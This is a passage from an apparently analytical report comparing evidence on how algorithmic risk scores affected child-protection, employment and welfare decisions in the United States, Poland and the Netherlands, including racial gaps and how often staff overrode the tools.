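Whether the tool narrowed the gap in practice is a separate question, with workers' decisions before August 2016 as the baseline. The main estimates, in percentage points, are:

| Study | Comparison | Period | Racial gap in investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Tool alone, then workers with the tool | August 2016 to May 2018 | 20 → 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Tool alone, then workers with the tool | August 2016 to December 2017 | 15 → 9 |
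| Cheng and colleagues | Before, then after the tool | January 2015 to May 2018 | 11.3 → 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Before, then after the tool | January 2015 to December 2017 | 9 → 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before, then after the tool | January 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 → 7.6 |

The first two rows both show that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap. Their levels differ somewhat because Cheng and colleagues count children, while Fogliato and colleagues count referrals and compare those involving a Black child with all others. Cheng and colleagues' claim that workers reduced the gap is compatible with Rittenhouse and colleagues' claim that the tool reduced it. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the gap was largest for the tool alone, smaller for workers before the tool was introduced and smallest for workers using it.

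The findings in the last two rows still conflict on the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in it, even after adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker. They also found no significant change in the gap between poor and better-off neighbourhoods, although the raw gap fell from 5 points to 1. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. When they compared referrals with similar scores and characteristics, the gap was smaller to begin with, at 6.4 points, and fell by 3.1 points, or 48%.

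Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues studied about 23,600 referrals, while Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000, so the smaller study could easily miss a fall of two points. The two studies also agree more closely on high-risk families. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell by 6 points among referrals that scored 18 to 20. In one of Fogliato and colleagues' models, the gap narrowed by 4.5 points more for referrals that qualified for the flag than for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

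Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived, when the fault was already present, and later returned part of the way to its earlier level. The gap stayed smaller only among high-risk referrals. The timing counts against the fault as an explanation, even though most flags were missing during the period that Fogliato and colleagues studied.

### Why the default could narrow the gap

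Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the narrower racial gap to the default of investigating cases with the highest scores. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated high-risk Black families more often than high-risk white families. Because a supervisor must override the default to prevent an investigation, workers have less discretion to treat the two groups differently.

However, the default also applies to a larger share of Black families, which can offset the benefit. In a hypothetical county, 40% of Black families and 20% of white families are high risk. Workers investigate 75% of the high-risk Black families and 65% of the high-risk white families. A default then raises both rates to 85%, which closes the gap among high-risk families. But the overall investigation rate rises by 4 points for both groups (0.4 × 10 for Black families and 0.2 × 20 for white families),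 so the overall gap does not change. This is one reason the racial gap could shrink a lot among high-risk referrals but only a little, or not at all, overall.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures suggest that the tool mainly led to more investigations of high-risk white families, so a smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean that Black families faced fewer investigations. In Kentucky, the bail recommendation was lenient, and white defendants benefited because judges followed it more often for them. In Allegheny County, the default was the more intrusive decision, to investigate, and more consistent use of the tool meant investigating more white families.

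### Home removals and the county's own evaluations

The gap in home removals also narrowed. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 1.9 points. They also used abuse referrals as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them whatever the score. The estimated reduction was then similar, at 1.7 points or 48% of the earlier gap, but significant only at the 10% level.

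The comparison with abuse referrals helps rule out other changes in the county that affected Black and white families differently. It cannot do this for investigations, because abuse referrals are always investigated. The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations is therefore weaker, and it depends on the rates for Black and white families having otherwise followed similar trends. Cheng and colleagues point out that several policies changed around the same time, including Pennsylvania's child-abuse law.

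Rittenhouse and colleagues also argue that decisions improved for both groups. The share of referrals that the county closed but that were followed by the child's removal from home within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. This is encouraging, but removal is an imperfect measure of harm to a child because it depends on the decisions of officials and a court.

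Two of the three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the tool. They disclose this in the paper, along with their continuing work for the county and interests in a data-analytics company. Alexandra Chouldechova, who worked on both studies of the fault, had earlier audited the tool with Vaithianathan. These ties make independent evaluations more valuable, though they do not make the findings wrong.

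The county commissioned an evaluation of the tool from Stanford University. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) checked whether existing trends changed when the county introduced the tool, and followed referrals for 17 months afterwards. According to Cheng and colleagues, the racial gap in investigation rates narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that accuracy improved mainly for white children, and that the study had limited power to detect effects. The study therefore provides no good evidence of a large or consistent benefit across racial groups, although the county announced that the tool had reduced racial disparities.

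Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) later evaluated a newer version of the tool. According to the county's review, they found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared. They also found that the county opened about 20% fewer cases after investigating neglect referrals. But the fall was similar for abuse referrals, where the tool had no role, so something else may have caused it.

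### The critics' case and the county's reply

Critics object that the tool relies on records of people who use public services. The county's behavioural health data include poorer families who use public clinics but not families who pay for private therapy. Bruce Noel, who oversees the hotline workers, acknowledged this problem in the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The news agency reported that the tool had flagged 32.5% of Black children for mandatory investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked whether the tool was worth its cost of more than a million dollars if workers disagreed with it and racial gaps stayed "essentially level".

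Erin Dalton, the department's director, called Cheng and colleagues' comparison "hypothetical" because the county would never let the tool decide alone. The word fairly describes the 20-point gap but does not fully answer the critics, because the flag changes the default for real families. Dalton's stronger argument is that without the tool, workers must make some 15,000 decisions a year with very incomplete information. The county says that before it had the tool, workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

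The county has changed its position on whether the tool narrows racial gaps. In 2022 it gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm" on the gap in investigations. By 2024 the department stated in a review that the tool was reducing racial disparities, citing a 2023 version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study in which the gap among the highest-risk referrals had fallen by 83%. In the version published in 2026, the figure is 65%. Better data and methods may explain these changes, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it.

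Families cannot check how the tool affected their case, because the county does not tell them their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents, told the Associated Press that the county had resisted even when a judge demanded a family's score. Dalton worries that some parents would avoid services they need if they could see their scores.

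## Similar risk scores in other child-protection agencies

Researchers in Allegheny County mostly had to compare decisions before and after the tool arrived, because the county did not randomise which families' scores staff could see. Researchers elsewhere randomised access to similar scores in two agencies, and studied other agencies that adopted a score without randomisation. The agencies differed in when they used the score (to decide whether to investigate a family, or during the investigation) and in whether a team or individual staff made the decision. These differences may help explain why a score changes decisions in one agency and barely affects them in another.

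### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 (*Better Together?*, 2026). Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the Allegheny tool, built the county's score with colleagues. Like the Allegheny score, it ran from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and left out race and the current allegation. The predicted chance of removal rose from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20. Most of the score's predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

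Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through the new referrals. Somebody read out the allegation, a team member (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. The software showed no score for a random group of households, and a household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. Workers could ignore the tool without consequences, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

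The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they could see the score. But children whose teams could see it had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and its 90% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39%.

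A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. Hospital records are still a better measure than home removals or new referrals, because child-protection staff do not create them.

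The score seems to have helped teams choose which families to investigate. Uninvestigated children came to less harm when teams had the score, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Because access to the score was random, this suggests that teams with it missed fewer children in danger. Investigators, who normally did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to it, compared with 6% when it did not.

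The developers' research centre handled the randomisation, and coding mistakes complicated the trial. One mistake overwrote the status of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills had to drop. After an attempted repair in March 2021, the software randomised children with no mother on record individually, but if it put one child in the group with visible scores, it put all the siblings there too. Three such siblings therefore had a 1 in 8 chance (½ × ½ × ½) of having no visible score, instead of 1 in 2. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, and the two groups looked similar on the characteristics they checked.

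### Why teams did not investigate more high-scoring families

Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it. In both groups, the investigation rate was about the same at every level of risk, even though children with higher scores went on to suffer more harm.

One reason is that state law bases the decision to investigate on the allegation. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it. Many high-scoring families were also already in contact with the agency. About 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered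 how much an investigation would help, while the score predicted only the likelihood of removal. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

A score can help teams choose which families to investigate without changing how many they investigate. Suppose 100 families have a score of 20, and teams investigate 30 of them whether or not they see the score. If seeing it makes teams look harder at what has changed in each family, the number of visits that reach a child in serious danger could rise from 10 to 20. An auditor who measured only adherence would conclude that the score had no effect.

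In the trial, among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score and about 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.070). These results suggest that a default to investigate the highest scores, like Allegheny County's, might have helped teams that could not see the score but would have added much less for teams that could.

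### What the discussion notes show

Grimon and Mills searched teams' notes for certain words to find out how their reasoning changed. Notes mentioned siblings or custody in about 63% of cases with the score available, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). Words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of cases with the score and 65% without it (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was different this time.

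The health benefits were also concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This supports the explanation, because teams would gain the most from extra attention in these cases. But the changes in wording are small, and Grimon and Mills chose the word groups to match what they thought the tool might draw attention to. They also cannot rule out that the score worked mainly as a reminder to think about family history, whatever its value. A trial that gave some teams a written summary of the history instead of a score would help settle this.

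### Black children and the problem of small groups

In Grimon and Mills' main regression, teams without the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with below-median scores. This gap shrank to about 2 points when teams had the score. The result is fragile, and the paper's text gives the first gap as 60 points rather than 43. Among children with higher scores, the gap was about 11 points whether or not teams had the score.

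Only 170 of the children, or 4%, were Black. Dividing them by score and by access to the tool could leave as few as 23 in the smallest group, so a different decision about one child would change that group's investigation rate by about 4 percentage points. Siblings also share a decision, which leaves even fewer independent cases. Across Black children at all scores, the gap fell from 20 points to 7, but this was not statistically significant. The test that Grimon and Mills registered in advance, which used the full 1-to-20 score instead of dividing children at the median, was not significant either. The score may well have prevented needless investigations of Black families, but a trial in a county with a larger Black population would be needed to confirm it.

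Small numbers also limit what the trial shows about health. The gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and their peers shrank by 55% to 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error involving a statistical software command.

### Simulating decisions by the algorithm alone

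The law did not allow the county to let the algorithm decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%. This created four groups:

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
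| **Workers did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

For the group in the bottom left, simulated harm is the harm the child actually suffered (*y*) minus the assumed benefit of an investigation (*R*), but never less than the lowest possible value of the index. If a child's harm was 0.8 and the assumed benefit is 0.5, the simulated harm is 0.3. Nobody knows the true benefit, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

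The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, because it means that no child is harmed when the algorithm skips a family that workers investigated. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, since harm differs by about half a standard deviation between children who were placed in foster care and those who were not.

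Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm outperformed either people or the algorithm alone, but their advantage over the algorithm alone was not statistically significant. The simulation also assumes that an investigation helps every child by the same amount.

The results on who would face an investigation need fewer assumptions. Decisions made by the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers' decisions did without the score. In the simulation, the algorithm alone did not reduce harm to those children any more than workers using the score did, despite the extra investigations.

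### Northampton County: a score for supervisors

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors saw a risk score during investigations, when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to the score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

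Unlike the Colorado teams, the Northampton County supervisors acted on high scores, perhaps because they saw them at a later stage of the case. A Colorado team first had to decide whether the allegation justified an investigation, and the score had no bearing on that question. In Northampton County the investigation was already under way, so a prediction of future harm was more relevant to the supervisors' decision. Neither trial tested this explanation, because neither gave the same score to staff at both stages.

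The results of the two trials may also differ less than they seem to. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in removals in Colorado, but they had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change, so they could easily have missed a modest rise in foster-care placements.

The fall in later reports is encouraging but a less direct sign of safety than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that neighbours or teachers might report, so an increase in placements could by itself reduce reports. In Colorado, new referrals barely changed even though injury admissions fell, and Grimon and Mills consider referral counts a noisy measure of how children are doing.

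Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. This is reassuring because foster care is one of the most drastic steps an agency can take, and supervisors chose it more often for one group of children. This finding does not show that the score narrowed the gaps, and it does not by itself rule out a small increase.

### A score that appeared only in the morning

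*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates how a risk score affected decisions made between October 2020 and September 2023 in a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, the case-management system could display the score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The paper uses this difference as a rough experiment.

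The tool closely resembled Colorado's. It too predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years and left out the current allegation, and teams could ignore it. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss as many as four referrals. They could close a referral, send it for an informal family assessment or open a formal investigation. A formal investigation could put a parent on a state register and bar them from some jobs.

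Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams that could see the risk score opened fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they opened to the gentler track. They found no such effect for high-risk families. The effects were small and weakened over time. In a simple model, access to the score reduced the share of very-low-risk referrals opened by about 6 percentage points. When the model adjusted for the supervisor, date and details of the case, the estimate was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

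The shift to the gentler track is even less certain. When the score was available, teams closed more low-risk referrals, so a smaller share of all low-risk referrals went to that track. Any shift must therefore be among the cases that teams still opened, and the results vary from one model to another.

This evidence is much weaker than a sample of about 130,000 observations suggests. Each observation is one child named in one referral, and the main regressions use only 6,845 to 22,804 of them. Morning and afternoon meetings also handled different cases. After the tool arrived, morning teams opened 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Haim and Vaithianathan could not check whether this gap existed before the tool, because the earlier timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning meetings from afternoon ones.

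The tool's influence faded even though teams consulted it more often. Workers may have learned to judge risk as the tool did, or they may have looked at the score out of habit and disregarded it. The predictions may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest these explanations but could not test them. If workers did learn from the score, they could have used what they learned in the afternoon too, which would have shrunk the difference between the sessions even though the tool still influenced decisions.

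The screen also showed a colour, from green to red, which staff could have read as a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals with scores just above and just below each change of colour. Teams opened more cases, and more formal investigations, when a score was just high enough to be red rather than orange. Most other colour changes had no detectable effect. This modestly supports Albright's argument from Kentucky that the presentation of a score can affect decisions separately from the risk it measures.

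### The Eckerd tool in 121 counties

Each of these studies covers one county. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, analysed more than a million investigations from 121 counties in eight states. All 121 counties adopted a score for use during investigations, and 116 used the same product, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. It flags children whose predicted chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within a year is above 50%. When a child is flagged, the caseworker commonly goes through the evidence again and a supervisor reviews the file independently.

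Eiermann matched investigations from the year after a county adopted a risk score with similar ones from the same county the year before. The share in which staff confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. It fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 for Black children and 0.5 for white children. All of these falls except the one for white children were statistically significant.

These three estimates don't establish that racial gaps narrowed, because the differences between them are smaller than their margins of error. The fall for Black children also disappeared when Eiermann left out the two months on either side of the adoption date, and the study had no comparison group of counties that never adopted a tool.

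Confirmations rose by 2.1 points for the tenth of children at highest risk. Eiermann had to estimate risk separately because the companies' scores were not available. These highest-risk children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family that received public assistance. Eiermann therefore concludes that the tools reduced intervention among minorities but increased it among the poor. The conclusion about the poor is indirect, since it relies on the link between risk and poverty rather than a separate estimate for poor families. The sizes of these effects are also uncertain, because the effects for the ten risk groups average out to a slight rise in confirmations, while the overall estimate shows a fall.

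The tools did not appear to prevent repeated maltreatment, which was their main aim. Further confirmed cases within a year became 1.3 points more common after adoption. But Eiermann found the same increase when using a false adoption date one year earlier for each county, so the tools probably did not cause it.

According to Eiermann, a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues also found that the Eckerd process did not prevent repeat contact with the agency. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the study's findings on inequality as mixed, even within one state. Investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities shrank in others.

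Eiermann found that poverty, population, the share of minority children, workload and funding did not explain why the effects differed so much between counties. The way local staff used the scores remains a plausible explanation, but the national data contain no record of it.

### Teams, timing and the freedom to ignore a score

The four studies line up as follows:

| | Stage | Who decided | What a high score required | Time with the score | Main change |
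|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado county | Whether to investigate | Team of about five | Nothing | 17 months | Same number of investigations, fewer injury admissions |
| Western county | Whether to investigate | Team of up to four | Nothing | About 20 months | Slightly fewer low-risk referrals opened at first |
| Northampton County | During the investigation | Supervisor | Supervisors kept their discretion | 14 months | More placements and services at the highest scores |
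| 121 counties | During the investigation | Caseworker and supervisor | Usually a second review | 12 months | Fewer confirmed cases overall, more among the highest-risk tenth |

Staff intervened more with the highest-risk families in the two studies of scores used during investigations, but not in the two where teams decided whether to investigate. The studies can't show whether this difference comes from the teams or from the stage at which the score was used, because every county that used teams also used the score before an investigation. Teams could make a difference because colleagues can question one another before they accept a score, and Haim and Vaithianathan argue that group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern.

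Grimon and Mills came closest to testing the role of teams, by comparing larger teams with smaller ones. On some measures, the score reduced inequality in harm more in larger teams, but they could not detect a difference in the overall benefit to children. The county did not assign team size at random, and no team had only one member. Grimon and Mills also cite a 2023 laboratory study by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, in which groups with an algorithm's advice about reoffending made fairer decisions than individuals did.

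Colorado workers' knowledge that the score left out the current allegation may also have helped. Their training included examples of allegations that should outweigh the score, and at the end of the trial supervisors still correctly described it as a summary of history. It is reasonable to think that leaving the allegation for workers to judge helped, but no trial has compared a score that includes the current allegation with one that doesn't. The western county's tool also left out the current allegation, and it produced much less visible change.

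This contrast may partly reflect what the researchers could measure. Haim and Vaithianathan had no hospital records. Grimon and Mills would also have found almost nothing if they had looked only at how often teams investigated families at each level of risk. The western county's teams may have chosen better among families with the same score, but we can't tell from their decisions alone.

Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma in voluntary use, because staff may come to ignore a tool unless the agency makes its advice harder to reject. They suggest that agencies consider a default like Allegheny County's for high-risk families. The Colorado trial weakens the case for such a default, since children there seem to have benefited without any rise in adherence. But the trial lasted only 17 months. The benefit was about the same for families who entered during the first three-quarters of the trial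 and absent for those who entered in the last quarter, but the later families' hospital records covered a much shorter period, so it is unclear whether the benefit would have lasted.

Developers were closely involved in the research on both screening tools. Vaithianathan co-wrote the study of the western county. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but their trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the developers supplied the scores and the record of who could see them. The hospital records came from a separate source, so the health results are harder to attribute to the developers' influence.

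Many agencies have stopped using risk scores during investigations. Eiermann reports that since late 2018 more places have dropped such tools than adopted them, usually because of doubts about their long-term benefit, not because of cost.

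## Benefit and employment offices in Europe, and the legal duty of human review

Staff at Polish job centres followed algorithmic recommendations much more often than the American courts and child-protection agencies did. The Polish staff could change an algorithm's recommendation about an unemployed person but did so in fewer than 4% of cases, although many of them disliked the tool. This matters beyond Poland because European law relies on people with the power to overrule a computer to use that power when necessary.

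### How Poland sorted unemployed people

Poland's labour ministry began developing a software tool in 2012, when more than 2 million people were registered as unemployed. Job centres had little to offer them. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in an employment programme such as training or subsidised work. From 2014, the tool helped decide who could apply for these places.

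The software used 24 questions. It answered eight of them, including those about age, gender and education, from existing records. A caseworker asked the other 16 in an interview and picked from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, with more for people the ministry considered harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for how far the person was from finding a job and one for how ready they were to work. It multiplied each total by a coefficient, compared the results with fixed boundaries and recommended one of three profiles. The shares below are HIIG's figures from January 2018.

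| Profile | Share of unemployed people | What it opened | What it closed or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified | Most other programmes |
| II | 65% | Job placement, career advice, training, subsidised work and help with starting a business, if there was money | Anyone who did not cooperate could lose all entitlements |
| III | 33% | Special programmes and outsourced services, which hardly existed | All regular programmes, though also the duty to look for work |

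The ministry tried different versions of this tool's formula on pilot data until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the other two. It later changed the target to 70% for profile II and 15% for each of the others. Unlike the American tools, this one did not estimate the likelihood of any outcome. A caseworker who accepted a profile was therefore following a decision about how to ration places, which the software presented as an assessment of the person.

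Some of the scoring also conflicted with the law. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work, and under the ministry's handbook, every answer except "nothing" counted as a good sign. One of those answers was working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, which cut them off from most help. This does not show that profiling made access more unequal, because the caseworkers who chose who got the scarce places until 2014 may have passed over the same groups.

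### Why Polish staff rarely changed a profile

Accounts of the Polish case usually say that caseworkers were reluctant to override the algorithm because they lacked time, feared questions from their superiors and believed it was objective. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were reluctant to override the tool even though they were critical of it. They point to electronic surveillance, management and working conditions as reasons.

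Their findings fit the first two reasons better than the third. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. Some caseworkers may still have trusted the software, but many apparently followed advice they did not believe in. The rules encouraged this, because caseworkers had to justify changing a recommendation but not accepting it. The ministry also kept the formula secret, which must have made a result harder to dispute.

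Caseworkers could also disagree less visibly, by adjusting the answers they entered. A caseworker might want to send someone on a welding course when accurate answers would lead to profile III. By choosing a milder "main obstacle", the caseworker can get the software to recommend profile II and then accept it. The file then shows an accepted recommendation, even though the caseworker decided the outcome. The 4% figure therefore understates how much discretion staff used. An auditor would struggle to find these cases, or to check whether caseworkers helped some groups this way more often than others.

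*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that jobseekers had no right to appeal against their profile, although many complained under general administrative law.

Swiss caseworkers departed from an algorithm's advice much more freely than Polish ones. In a randomised trial from the mid-2000s, Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner gave half the caseworkers in several job centres a system that predicted how well each employment programme would work for each client and suggested the best one. The caseworkers largely ignored it. They kept full discretion over the choice of programme, whereas in Poland the profile determined what a person could apply for, and staff had to defend any change.

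Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such a system. The Polish case suggests this is risky, because pressure to comply would make caseworkers follow a bad formula just as readily as a good one. *How Context Matters*, a later analysis of the Polish case, argues that research on over-reliance has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how well staff oversee an algorithm.

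### Selective adherence and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Polish override rate does not measure whether staff followed the advice more readily for some groups. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

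| Experiment | Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the first result as a lack of evidence for automation bias. Their test was fairly narrow, though, because the two groups would look the same if participants relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert. The experiments are better evidence that participants gave the algorithm's advice no special weight than that they used it well.

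The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A neutral score therefore may not lead to neutral decisions, because people can apply it unequally.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

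In that scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

Software and staff decisions together harmed parents who applied for childcare benefit in the Netherlands. A risk model scored applications, and employees reviewed those with the highest scores. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Employees received the score without the reasons for it, and could then stop payments and demand documents from the parents.

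Officials also applied the law harshly. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove they had made a small payment towards childcare, the authority could demand all of it back. It often refused repayment plans to parents whom it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Some investigations started with suspicions about a childminding agency rather than with the risk model, and staff sometimes singled out people by nationality themselves. The 35,000 parents therefore include many whom the model never selected.

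Human review of the selected files gave parents little protection because the reviewers worked under the same suspicion and strict rules. The scandal resembles selective adherence, since a high score for a foreign parent confirmed what some officials already believed. However, nobody has shown that officials followed the scores more readily for foreign parents than for Dutch ones.

The scandal is also only one possible explanation for how the civil servants answered in the experiment. They may have been less prejudiced than the public to begin with, or more careful about how their answers would look. Without a similar experiment on civil servants before the scandal, these explanations are hard to separate.

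A related experiment with Dutch police officers, *‘Just like I thought’*, found that they trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Relying on intuition could help officers reject faulty advice when their instincts are good, but it also means a fair system may not correct an officer's bias.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

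Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so wrongly flagged applicants faced a burden even if their applications succeeded.

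The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Applications with a score above 0.56 went for further checks. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom to which the city gave its code and test results, includes these figures for the original model:

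| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on most of these measures but against Dutch applicants on the third. The measures disagree because investigators had classed a larger share of non-Dutch applications as worth investigating (about 60%, against 47% of Dutch applications, calculated from the table). If that difference partly reflected the investigators' own prejudice, the prejudice affects every measure in the table.

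Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that mistaken investigations would fall equally on each group. It changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and facts more common among non-Western applicants.

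In testing, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications are worth investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all these definitions of fairness at once.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating.

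The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a gap of this size would often arise by chance.

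Amsterdam had also planned for human review. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes a process in which one employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions to prevent automation bias. These precautions mattered for the test results as well as for applicants. A flag counted as wrong only if staff disagreed with it, so staff who deferred to the model would have made it look more accurate than it was.

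The sources disagree about whether the pilot compared the model directly with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with the old process relies on data from an earlier period.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he could hardly have justified continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to improve it. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they, like the algorithm, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

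### What European law requires

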